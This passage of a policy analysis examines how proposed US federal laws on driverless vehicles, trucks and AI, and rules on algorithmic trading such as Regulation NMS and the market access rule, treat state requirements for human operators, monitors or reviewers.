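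The argument is stronger when the manufacturer runs its own fleet. A robotaxi company that develops its own driving system could argue that a rule requiring a monitor in every car stops it from introducing driverless vehicles into interstate commerce. The state could rely on another part of the SELF DRIVE Act, under which the clause does not limit state or local authority over traffic laws. The monitor rule would probably survive, because a rule about who must sit in the driver's seat looks like a traffic law, and Florida's waiver of the human operator requirement is in its traffic code.

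California's requirement of 500,000 test miles with a safety driver would be a closer case than Colorado's requirement. It applies directly to manufacturers, so it looks more like a partial prohibition. California could still answer that it regulates driving on its roads and does not restrict what manufacturers sell.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), offered by Representative Gus Bilirakis of Florida, would add state authority over the operation of vehicles to the list of powers that the bill preserves, if that authority is "unrelated to the design, construction, or performance" of the driving system. This would help a state that wanted a person on board to secure cargo or help passengers. It would be less useful to a state that wanted someone on board because it didn't trust the software, since a court could easily find that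 such a rule was related to performance. Traffic laws would remain on the list, so the addition shouldn't leave any state worse off.

The bill's protection for traffic laws applies only to the new preemption clause. Existing federal law prevents a state from setting its own standard for an aspect of vehicle performance that a federal standard covers. If the federal government adopted a safety-case standard, a company could claim that a state's human-backup rule was a competing standard for the driving system. This argument seems weak because the rule would govern staffing, not how companies build the vehicle.

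Sidley says uniform national rules would require further legislation, and gives the SELF DRIVE Act as an example. The bill would probably make the rules on what manufacturers can sell more uniform, but it would do little about state laws on who must be in the vehicle.

### The BUILD America 250 Act

The BUILD America 250 Act is a five-year, $580 billion transportation bill that includes a short part on automated trucks. Sam Graves, the Republican who chairs the House transportation committee, introduced it on May 19, 2026, with the committee's senior Democrat, Rick Larsen, and three others, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Building Unrivaled Infrastructure and Long-term Development for America's 250th Act* (2026).

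Unlike the other two bills, this one would create federal oversight requirements. It would require a human operator on board automated trucks carrying hazardous materials that need warning placards, and on board vehicles that primarily carry children, such as school buses. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reports that a Level 3 truck would need a person in the driver's seat. These requirements are close to the compromise that Polis's office offered Colorado legislators, which also covered oversized vehicles.

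The bill would require remote drivers and remote assistants to have a license to operate commercial vehicles. They and the dispatchers of driverless trucks would have to be in the United States. Time spent monitoring an automated truck would count as driving time under the federal limits on working hours, so a company could not have one person watch screens for a 16-hour shift. An 18-member committee drawn from industry, labor, insurers and others would advise on further rules. According to Peters and colleagues, one of its topics would be how many vehicles a single remote or fallback driver could safely handle. A rule on this could be expensive, since the savings from remote supervision depend on each person covering many vehicles.

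Representative Jesús García of Illinois tried to extend the on-board requirement to public transit and long-distance coaches. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Amendment Offered by Mr. García of Illinois* (2026) would have required automated vehicles designed for more than eight passengers to carry an operator for ten years. The president could have extended this period by up to a year at a time, to a maximum of fifteen years in total. After that, each vehicle would still have needed a licensed operator unless a federal bus-testing facility found that human operators were unnecessary for certain tasks. These included taking control if the technology failed, helping disabled passengers board, dealing with unruly passengers, and making "ethical judgments based on intuition, philosophy, and moral values".

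The committee did not adopt García's amendment, according to an amendment tracker by AMPO (2026), an association of regional transportation planning bodies. The amendment would also have inserted the words "properly qualified and licensed to operate the vehicle" after "operator" in the existing on-board requirement. This suggests that the original wording left some doubt about whether the person on a school bus had to be able to drive it. Sidley reports a separate licensing duty for "safety drivers", but someone on board only to look after the children might not count as one.

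Like the SELF DRIVE Act, the bill relies on a safety case, but it sets a different standard. The manufacturer would have to show that its truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. Marc Scribner, a policy analyst interviewed for Reason's *Driverless Cars* (2026), argues that conventional performance standards don't suit driverless technology because experts haven't agreed on what to measure or how to test it. Because the manufacturer would certify its own compliance, much would depend on how closely the government examined its safety case.

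Sidley sees a tension between the safety case and the requirement to have a person on board. If a system must already be as safe as a human driver, banning driverless school buses might keep a safer vehicle off the road. But the bill lets a school bus drive itself as long as a person is on board, and that person can evacuate the children or stop a fight however well the software drives. The objection is stronger for hazardous cargo on an ordinary highway trip, when the person would have little to do except monitor the driving.

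### The federal test for state truck rules

The BUILD America 250 Act would leave state operator laws to an existing procedure in section 31141 of title 49 of the U.S. Code. FMCSA uses this section to review state laws on the safety of commercial vehicles. If a state law is "additional to or more stringent than" a federal regulation, the state may still enforce it unless FMCSA finds one of three things:

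- The law has no safety benefit.
- It is incompatible with the federal regulation.
- It would put an unreasonable burden on interstate commerce.

If Colorado required a licensed person in the cab of every automated truck, FMCSA could easily find that the law went beyond federal rules, which do not require a driver under the agency's 2018 interpretation. Trucks carrying hazardous materials would be a partial exception, since the bill would require a person on board.

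FMCSA would find it harder to show that the law had no safety benefit, because it would need evidence that requiring a person as well as automation adds no safety. A manufacturer's safety case might show that its automated truck is as safe as one with a human driver, but Colorado would require both automation and a person, and that combination might be safer than either alone.

Incompatibility would also be hard to show, because a company could obey both sets of rules by putting someone in the cab. To find the rules incompatible, FMCSA would have to interpret the federal rules as protecting a company's choice to run trucks without a driver. The AMERICA DRIVES Act would make that interpretation much easier by permitting driverless trucks.

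The burden on interstate commerce is probably FMCSA's best ground. A driverless truck going from Texas to Utah would have to pick up a licensed person at the Colorado border or take another route. Colorado could respond that ordinary trucking companies already pay for a driver in every state, so its law adds no new cost to the industry. The outcome might depend on whether FMCSA and the courts compare the law's cost with ordinary trucking or driverless trucking.

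According to Sidley, section 31141 gives private parties no right to challenge a state rule in court, so a trucking company could not start this process by suing under it. Colorado's law would remain in force until FMCSA acted, and the agency has seldom used this power. The most prominent case was in 2018, when it acted against California's rules on meal and rest breaks for commercial drivers. A federal appeals court upheld that decision partly because of *Chevron* deference, the doctrine that courts should accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine in 2024, so FMCSA would now have to persuade a court that its interpretation of section 31141 was the best one.

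Section 31141 is therefore much weaker than the Florida and Texas statutes. Those statutes remove in advance the power to require a driver, while section 31141 gives a federal agency discretion to cancel a state's requirement after a proceeding. An administration that sympathized with the Teamsters could leave Colorado's law in place. Section 31141 also would not stop FMCSA from writing its own oversight requirement.

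### Disagreement over the truck bill's reach

After the committee approved the bill, Fong's office described its truck provisions as a federal framework "over state laws requiring human drivers". The office said the provisions would authorize interstate operation without human or remote drivers, codify FMCSA's 2018 interpretation and prohibit regulations that "uniquely burden" automated vehicles. Jacobin's *Congress Is Trying to Preempt State Robotruck Regulations* (2026), which opposed the bill, described it in similarly broad terms, reporting that it would block states from establishing safeguards for driverless trucks.

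Both law firms thought the bill would do much less. Sidley wrote that it would open the door to preemption only "slightly" and that states would keep considerable freedom to restrict automated vehicles. Peters and colleagues, of Holland & Knight, wrote that it "maintains" the existing preemption of state truck-safety laws and clarifies that this covers automated trucks. Since an automated truck is still a commercial motor vehicle, FMCSA could probably use section 31141 against a state operator law even without the bill.

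The law firms' account is closer to that of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, whose *ANS BUILD America 250 Section by Section* says the preemption provision amends section 31141 to "ensure" that automated trucks are included. Neither the committee's document nor the law firms mention a general permission to run trucks without drivers or a ban on burdensome federal rules.

Fong's office seems to have mostly described the AMERICA DRIVES Act. Its list closely follows that bill, including the 2027 deadline for updating the driver rules. Under the BUILD America 250 Act, the advisory committee would instead recommend how those rules should apply to automated trucks. The bill does keep some of Fong's smaller provisions, including the warning beacons and an exemption from width limits for sensors and other equipment. In the same press release, the head of the Autonomous Vehicle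 Industry Association said only that the bill included "key provisions" of the AMERICA DRIVES Act. The association's general counsel was also careful, telling Trucking Dive that the federal safety rules "can" preempt conflicting state laws.

A company could still argue that, by requiring a person on board only for certain vehicles, Congress meant to let other automated trucks run without one in every state. That argument is weaker than the one under the AMERICA DRIVES Act, which grants the permission outright. A court might also ask why Congress had kept a procedure for reviewing state laws one at a time if it meant to override all operator laws at once.

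### Status in December 2026

The BUILD America 250 Act made the most progress, but only in committee. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026) approved it by 62 votes to 2, with Jerrold Nadler and Scott Perry opposed. Holland & Knight wrote in a headline that the House had passed the framework, but correctly described a committee vote in the text. In July, Graves said the bill would not reach the House floor until after the August recess (Ogozalek, 2026, *Graves*).

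Congress had meant to pass the bill by September 30, when the existing transportation law expired. Instead, it extended the deadline for federal highway and transit programs to December 11, according to *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11* (Obando, 2026). As of December 5, that extension had six days left. Another extension would keep the programs going without enacting any of the provisions on automated trucks.

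The AMERICA DRIVES Act was more likely to become part of a larger bill than to pass alone. While it awaited committee action, Transport Topics' *House Lawmakers Lead Push on Autonomous Truck Policy* described it as a proposal for Congress to consider when writing the highway bill. The SELF DRIVE Act stalled after a House subcommittee advanced it in February. By June, the full Energy and Commerce Committee had not reached bipartisan agreement on it, but its leaders still hoped to add it to the highway package. The Senate Commerce Committee was reportedly working on a bill covering both trucks and cars, but Peters and colleagues could not tell how much it would differ from the House's proposals or when senators might consider it.

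Any of these bills that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it. The truck provisions may return quickly. Davis (2026) reports in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* that the Democrat likely to lead the House transportation committee wants to use the BUILD America 250 Act as the starting point for a new bill in 2027, a plan Davis opposes.

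## Human involvement in automated trading rules

Florida and Texas prevent public bodies from requiring a human driver in automated vehicles. The main American and European rules on trading algorithms contain no similar ban, and several require firms to have people monitor the software. The nearest equivalent is Regulation NMS, the 2005 rules in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, favored automatic execution over human traders.

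### Manual and automated quotations

A quotation is an offer to buy or sell a certain number of shares at a certain price. Several exchanges usually quote prices for the same stock, so an investor can pay more on one exchange than the price quoted on another. Rule 611, the core of Regulation NMS, requires exchanges and brokers to have procedures to avoid *trade-throughs*, which are trades executed at a worse price than another exchange's best quotation. The rule has exceptions, and it protects only quotations that count as automated.

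The definition of an automated quotation, which was still in force in July 2026 according to eCFR's *NMS security designation and definitions*, depends on how an exchange treats an "immediate-or-cancel" order, which is an order to trade only the shares available right away. The exchange must immediately and automatically fill the order up to the quotation's full size, cancel the rest, tell the sender what happened and update the quotation. Any other quotation is manual. The SEC's *Regulation NMS* (2005), the release adopting the rule, explains that "automatic" means no human has discretion over an order once it arrives. A person can still choose the price beforehand.

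Suppose an investor wants to buy 200 shares:

- Exchange A has an automated offer to sell 100 shares at $10.00.
- Exchange B, where a floor trader approves each sale, has a manual offer to sell 100 shares at $10.00.
- Exchange C has an automated offer to sell 200 shares at $10.02, and receives the investor's order.

Exchange C can't ignore A's quotation, so the first 100 shares have to come from A. But C can ignore B's quotation and sell the investor the other 100 shares at $10.02. The investor pays $2,002 before fees, although 200 shares were available for $2,000. The seller on Exchange B sells nothing, despite offering a better price than C.

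The investor could have sent half the order to B and waited for an answer. The SEC deliberately left investors that choice, and taking it might sometimes better fulfill a broker's separate duty to seek the best terms reasonably available. But B's seller is not entitled to orders that arrive elsewhere.

Manual quotations have two further disadvantages under Regulation NMS. Exchanges must have rules against posting a bid that equals ("locks") or exceeds ("crosses") another exchange's protected offer, but their members may lock or cross a manual quotation. Exchanges also share the revenue from selling combined market data, and the 2005 formula gave them nothing for manual quotations. *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026) reports that half of this revenue is allocated for quoting and that exchanges received more than $300 million of it in 2024.

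### Why the SEC excluded manual quotations

The SEC was mainly worried about delay. Exchanges had agreed since 1978 to avoid trading through one another's quotations, and their agreement did not distinguish manual quotations from automated ones. A broker who saw the best price on a trading floor had to wait for someone there to respond. This often took 15 seconds, compared with one second on an automated exchange. By then the floor's price might have disappeared, along with slightly worse prices that the customer could have had immediately on automated exchanges. The SEC also thought the agreement might give floor exchanges an unfair advantage over their faster competitors.

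The SEC first proposed to keep some protection for manual quotations. An automated exchange could have traded at a price worse than a manual quotation by no more than a set amount that depended on the share price. Nearly all commenters wanted to protect only automated quotations, and the agency came to agree.

Two floor exchanges announced at a 2004 hearing that they would add automatic execution while keeping their floors. The SEC accommodated such "hybrid" exchanges by applying the rule to each quotation separately. A hybrid exchange could post both automated and manual quotations if it labeled the manual ones and switched between the two only in defined circumstances. The Investment Company Institute, which represents mutual funds, had worried that without such limits exchanges would switch whenever it suited their members.

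The SEC objected that human traders were slow, and its reasoning doesn't depend on whether they make worse decisions than software. Some commenters asked for a maximum response time, suggesting limits from 250 milliseconds to one second, and an alert floor trader might occasionally have met the longest of these. The SEC declined to set a limit and adopted a stricter rule, a ban on human discretion that excludes even the fastest trader.

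In 2005, the SEC interpreted "immediate" in the rule to exclude any deliberate delay. This was a problem for IEX, a trading venue that wanted to become an exchange and deliberately delayed incoming orders by 350 microseconds, about a third of a millisecond. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Automated Quotations Under Regulation NMS* (2016) allowed deliberate delays that were too short to impair fair and efficient access to an exchange's quotations.

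The new interpretation did not help human traders, because a person needs roughly a fifth of a second to react to a signal, more than 500 times IEX's delay. The SEC also restated its view that a quotation is not automated if human intervention can determine what happens to an order after it arrives.

### The 2026 proposal to end the protection

On June 11, 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 611, the restrictions on locked and crossed markets, and some related definitions. *Wall Street regulator proposes to scrap 'order protection rule'* (Gillison, 2026) reported that the vote was unanimous, though only three of the commission's five seats were filled, all by Republicans. The original rule passed 3 to 2, according to WilmerHale's *The SEC Takes Aim at the Trade-Through Rule* (2026). Paul Atkins, who now chairs the SEC, dissented.

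*The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (SEC, 2026) argues for rescission on grounds that have little to do with human traders. It says the rule has raised costs, complicated trading and encouraged too many exchanges to open. Brokers must honor each exchange's protected quotation, so in practice they need a connection to every exchange, however small. The number of exchanges trading these stocks has grown from about eight in 2005 to 17 now, according to WilmerHale. The SEC estimates that a broker connected to all of them pays about $5.7 million a year for data and connections. The agency also thinks that modern order-routing technology and brokers' duty to seek the best terms make the rule unnecessary.

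Some institutional investors argued for rescission by telling the SEC that the rule makes brokers pursue small quotations on distant exchanges when they could be using their judgment to decide how best to fill a large order. Software now makes many of these decisions, so the benefit to human brokers may be small.

Opponents doubt that the remaining duty would protect investors. One view at the SEC's roundtables was that the duty is "neither enforced nor enforceable". Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, urged the agency to keep Rule 611 and argued that repealing it could harm investors.

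The rule was still in force in early December 2026. The comment period closed in August, and the SEC has received more than 1,200 letters. Gayed reported that in October the SEC's trading director, Jamie Selway, called repeal "a Q1 event in all likelihood", meaning the first quarter of 2027. In *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms*, Lyudvig (2026) also expected changes to Regulation NMS in early 2027.

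Repeal would treat manual and automated quotations more equally, but only by removing protection from the automated ones. In the example above, Exchange C could then ignore A's offer as well as B's, and B's seller would be no better off. Manual quotations might also keep their disadvantage in market data revenue for longer, since Selway expects changes to that formula only by the end of 2027. According to the *Rule 611 and 610e Comment Letter* (2026) from SIFMA, a trade group for securities firms, many other rules and market plans still refer to protected quotations. Repeal seems unlikely to bring many people back to trading floors, because customers who want speed would still avoid the floors.

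### The crash of May 6, 2010

A person who can't keep up with individual trades might still be able to supervise the system making them, but the 2010 flash crash showed that they may have very little time to act.

At 2:32 p.m. on May 6, 2010, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 stock-index futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) reconstructed the events in a joint report that September. The company had set its algorithm to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. When other traders began rapidly passing contracts back and forth, volume rose and the algorithm sold faster. The futures price fell about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41, and then another 1.7% in 15 seconds.

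At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared. When trading resumed, prices stabilized and soon began to recover. Nobody at the exchange had to notice the fall or decide what to do about it, and a person would have struggled to do either in time.

Individual stocks had no comparable pause across all exchanges. A market-wide halt would have applied only if the Dow Jones Industrial Average had fallen at least 10%, and it fell about 9%. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% higher or lower than a few minutes earlier. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, canceled these trades afterward.

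Automatic limits also made matters worse. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move so staff could assess the situation. Pausing was sensible for each firm, but when many paused together, few buyers remained. Staff at some firms then decided to stay out of the market.

The New York Stock Exchange's own safeguard gave people a larger role. When a stock moved too far too quickly, the exchange briefly suspended automatic execution so that floor traders and others could supply orders. Its quotations in that stock then became manual, and under Regulation NMS other exchanges could bypass them and keep trading at worse prices. A pause for human judgment on one exchange can do little if trading continues everywhere else, though the joint report did not identify these slowdowns as the main cause of the crash.

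The SEC responded with trading pauses that apply on every exchange. Under a system it approved in 2012, exchanges block trades outside a price band around a stock's recent average. If the stock stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. The software acts before people do, and the pause gives them time to assess what happened.

### Knight Capital and the market access rule

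In November 2010, the SEC adopted the market access rule, which covers brokers that send orders directly to an exchange or let customers do so. Before orders reach the exchange, the broker's systems must block any that appear erroneous or exceed preset credit or capital limits. The rule doesn't require a person to approve individual orders, but it keeps people responsible for these systems. The broker must control them itself, its surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades, and its chief executive must certify the controls every year.

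Knight Capital, one of the largest US stock-trading firms, had to comply with this rule when its software failed on August 1, 2012. The SEC described the failure in its 2013 order against the firm. Knight had installed new code on its order-routing servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. When the market opened, retired code on that server began sending orders and kept sending them after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of almost 1,500 trades a second. Knight lost more than $460 million.

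Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned an error involving the retired code. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Having a second technician review the installation might have been more useful, because someone could have done it earlier and without time pressure, but the firm had no written procedure requiring this.

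Once trading began, human intervention made the problem worse. Staff looked for the cause while the system was still running and removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers then began to malfunction too.

Knight's main tool for monitoring its positions produced no automatic alerts, so it relied entirely on people watching it, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. By the end, the firm had unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in stocks it had bought and $3.15 billion in stocks it had sold short. At the average pace those positions grew, the account would have passed its limit in about a second, so an automatic block would probably have prevented nearly all of the loss.

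Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the market access rule. The rule already required the kind of automatic limit that Knight lacked, so the failure is better evidence of poor compliance than of a gap in the law. It is also strong evidence against relying mainly on a person watching a screen to safeguard a system this fast.

### European standards and Regulation AT

The European Union requires both human monitoring and automatic limits. Under technical standards that took effect in January 2018, the trader in charge of an algorithm and a separate risk-control function must both monitor it in real time whenever it is sending orders. Their systems must produce alerts within five seconds of a problem, and the firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders on every trading venue at once.

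At its average rate, Knight could have made more than 7,000 trades in the five seconds before the first alert. But a way to cancel all outstanding orders could still have saved Knight a great deal of money, because its staff could have stopped the orders first and looked for the cause later. Canceling orders doesn't undo completed trades, so the standards also require automatic limits on the price, size and number of orders. If an algorithm repeats a strategy more than a set number of times, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on, a decision for which speed matters much less.

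The CFTC proposed similar duties for US futures markets in November 2015. Its Regulation AT would have required trading firms to set automatic limits, be able to cancel their orders and have qualified staff continuously monitor their algorithms. It would also have given the agency access to firms' source code without a subpoena, which the industry strongly opposed. A 2016 revision narrowed the proposal, but the CFTC never adopted either version.

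The CFTC withdrew Regulation AT in June 2020 and adopted three general principles that December. They require futures exchanges to have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, to use their own automatic controls on orders, and to report significant disruptions to the CFTC. The principles don't expressly require trading firms to have staff monitor their algorithms, but an exchange's own rules can. The withdrawal, like Governor Polis's vetoes in Colorado, didn't rule out a later proposal.

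## Bills on artificial intelligence that would block human-review rules

Most bills on artificial intelligence that would block human-review rules would do so through a general bar on state regulation of AI, or of some part of it. No American AI bill appears to explicitly forbid requiring a person to review a system's decisions. Florida's driverless-vehicle statute, by contrast, explicitly waives the requirement for a human operator.

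The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a House bill, comes closer than most to blocking human-review rules. It would let an AI system qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs, so no doctor would have to sign the prescription. But the system would need state authorization as well as clearance from the Food and Drug Administration, so a state that wanted a doctor involved could refuse to authorize it.

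### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into that year's budget bill. The original wording would have stopped states and their political subdivisions from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems" (quoted in Hung 2026). The last term matters most for human review because many review rules cover any software that scores or sorts people, whether or not it counts as AI.

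The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22. By then the ban covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" systems that had "entered into interstate commerce", according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The interstate commerce condition would have excluded few systems, since companies sell most such software across state lines. A new exemption for laws that impose criminal penalties could have narrowed the ban more.

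The ban also exempted laws that "remove legal impediments" to operating AI systems, according to The Register's *Trump's budget bill would kill state-level AI regulations*. Another passage allowed requirements in generally applicable laws if the requirements treated AI the same as other systems with comparable functions.

Under these exceptions, Florida's statute would have stayed in force because it removes a legal impediment. Kentucky's rule requiring a driver in heavy self-driving trucks restricted the use of an AI system, so the state probably could not have enforced it unless breaking it was a crime. Senator Maria Cantwell, who co-sponsored the amendment to remove the moratorium, mentioned autonomous vehicle laws among those that states could still pass without the moratorium, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in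 Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

The exemption for rules with criminal penalties would have given states that wanted human oversight a reason to make violations a crime, contrary to the bill's aim of lightening regulation. In Texas, for example, running a commercial driverless vehicle with neither a state authorization nor a human driver is a misdemeanor, so that rule might have survived. The same rule would have been much more likely to be blocked if it carried only a civil fine.

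The Senate's version tied the ten-year pause to $500 million in federal broadband funds, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. A state could have kept its human-review rules by giving up its share. That would have put pressure on states, especially rural ones, but it would not have been an anti-mandate law in the strict sense, because states could still have regulated.

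A majority of Republican governors opposed the moratorium in a letter to Congress, according to PBS News' *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who worried about state laws on child safety and privacy, negotiated a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted more laws. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* reported that the deal collapsed during the final voting session. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis voting to keep it.

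The vote is strong evidence that senators disliked a broad ban on state AI laws, at least in that bill. The main objections concerned children, consumers and the states' right to legislate, so the vote is weak evidence of their views on human review.

### The executive order

On December 11, 2025, President Trump issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in the Federal Register. It directs federal agencies to pressure states through lawsuits, funding conditions and federal rules until Congress sets a "minimally burdensome" national standard, but it does not void any state law.

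The order created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. States with such laws would lose access to some broadband money, as far as federal law allowed, and agencies would consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. A state that already had such a law might have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving a grant.

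A grant agreement in which a state promises not to enforce a human-review rule could work like a temporary law against such rules. If California accepted a three-year grant and promised not to enforce a rule that doctors review insurers' automated denials, the rule would remain in the state's code, but insurers would have little reason to obey it until the grant ended. Unlike a state bound by a federal ban, California would have agreed to the restriction and could refuse the next grant.

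Human-review rules do not fit the order's main targets very well. The Commerce Department's list had to include laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" or that unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information. When a doctor overrules a model's recommendation, the patient's treatment changes but the model's output does not. The department could still have listed a review rule as too burdensome, because reviewers cost money. The order exempts some topics from the legislation it calls for, including child safety and a state government's own use of AI, but not human review of private companies' decisions.

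The order named only Colorado's AI law as an example and objected to its ban on algorithmic discrimination. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) raised the same objection in July 2026, when it asked for comments on a statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, responded that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

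Even if the FTC is right about discrimination rules, its theory would be hard to extend to human-review rules. The executive order tied the FTC's statement to the federal ban on deceptive business practices, on the theory that a state can't force a model to give false answers. Having a person reconsider a refused loan doesn't deceive anyone, so a company challenging a review requirement would need to show that it contradicts some other federal rule.

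The White House sent Congress a four-page legislative framework on March 20, 2026, asking it to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", as quoted in eWeek's *Trump Releases Federal AI Blueprint to Shape US Tech Policy*. The White House also asked Congress to preempt state regulation of AI development, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. If a statute used the words "undue burdens", judges would decide whether most human-review rules survive, and they would have to weigh reviewers' wages against any errors the reviewers prevent.

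### The federal bills of 2026

Later bills were much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of *The Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

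Under the draft, development includes training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, and it ends when a company makes the model available for use. States would have kept their general laws and any law on what happens at or after deployment, including how companies use AI. They could therefore still have required a person to check a hiring program's rejections.

A requirement to build human control into a model before release would have been more likely to be blocked. In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. A similar duty that applied before release would probably have counted as regulating development. A state could have tried to avoid this by putting the duty on users, for instance by requiring a power company to be able to disconnect any AI system that controls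 its grid.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that many state laws don't clearly separate development from deployment. Some require companies to document or assess a system before anyone uses it. A human-review rule could be similarly hard to classify if it also set requirements for the model's design, such as producing explanations that a reviewer could understand. The rule would govern how the model is used, but complying with it might require retraining the model.

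Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill on July 23, 2026, with two more sponsors from each party, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas, all of them connected with catastrophic risk:

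- what developers disclose about those risks
- audits and other checks by outsiders
- reports of safety incidents

None of these covers an employee who reviews a system's decisions about loans, jobs or medical care. The bill also expressly lets states keep regulating companies that use AI, including through consumer protection and civil rights law, as long as the state imposes no substantive obligations on developers' training, evaluation or release of models.

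That condition could cause confusion, because the bill defines a developer as anyone who builds or owns a model, even for internal use. An insurer that trained its own claims software would be both a developer and a user. The insurer might argue that a duty to have doctors review the software's denials applied to it as a developer and so fell outside the exception. Losing the exception wouldn't matter, though, because the ban covers only the three areas above. Broadband Breakfast raises the more general concern that the bill's exceptions might not hold if courts read "developer" broadly.

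For the same reason, the FRONTIER Act might leave more room for shutdown duties than the June draft did. A state law that made developers keep a working off switch would not require disclosure, an outside audit, or an incident report. The act's list of three areas makes it difficult for a developer to argue that Congress meant to take over the whole subject of catastrophic risk.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes the risk of large enough harm from a model that, with "no meaningful human oversight or intervention", carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder or theft if a person did it. But the bill's section on state law contains no instruction for or against requiring such oversight.

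By November, Trahan wanted to give states more protection. In a summary of a revised approach, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and states could enforce anything more protective. A state's human-review rule would then be fairly secure, though a company could dispute whether a particular rule was more protective, for example by arguing that reviewers mostly introduced delays and errors.

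Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were drafting a separate bill to let the federal government block the release of unsafe models and override state AI laws. They had published no text, so the bill's effect on human-review rules was unknown.

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Like the driverless-truck bills, it will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress doesn't pass it. Democrats will then control the House, so the House is unlikely to revive anything like the 2025 moratorium. A bill setting a federal minimum seems more plausible, but President Trump would have to sign it or Congress would have to override a veto.

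### Which human-review duties would survive

States already have quite a few human-review requirements that a broad ban could block. Illinois requires licensed therapists to review and approve AI-generated treatment plans. California's privacy regulator lets people opt out of some automated decisions, but a business can often avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal to a person with authority to reverse the decision. The requirements below cover medical care, jobs and other important decisions about individuals.

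| Duty | 2025 moratorium, House version | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's rule on doctors and insurers | Doubtful, though criminal penalties might save part of it | Survives | Survives |
| California's vetoed bill on firing and discipline, had it become law | Unenforceable | Survives | Survives |
| Colorado's appeal to a person | Unenforceable | Survives | Survives |

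California enacted Senate Bill 1120 in 2024. The law lets health insurers use software to help decide whether treatment is medically necessary, but only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the relevant field, may deny, delay or modify care on that ground. An insurer can still let software approve treatment by itself.

The text of the House moratorium would have covered this rule, because the rule restricts what an automated system may do. One reasonable reply for California would have been that the rule applies to any "software tool" and so treats AI like comparable technology. That reply is weakened by the moratorium's coverage of automated decision systems, a category that would have included most of the other software under the rule.

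California would have had a better argument if it had relied on the exemption for criminal penalties. A willful violation of the statute that governs the state's health plans is a crime, so the state could probably have kept prosecuting plans that let software refuse care. It is less clear whether the state could also have imposed civil penalties. Some health insurance falls under a different part of California law, where this argument might not have worked.

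An older California rule would have provided a partial backup. It prohibits any "individual" other than a physician or competent health professional from denying care as medically unnecessary. Since the rule doesn't mention software, it looks like a general law that the moratorium wouldn't have blocked. But an insurer could have argued that a computer program isn't an individual, so the rule didn't apply to a denial in which no person took part.

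A 2025 Arizona law requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial based on medical necessity and exercise independent judgment. Because the law doesn't single out AI, the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws would probably have spared it under an exception for general laws.

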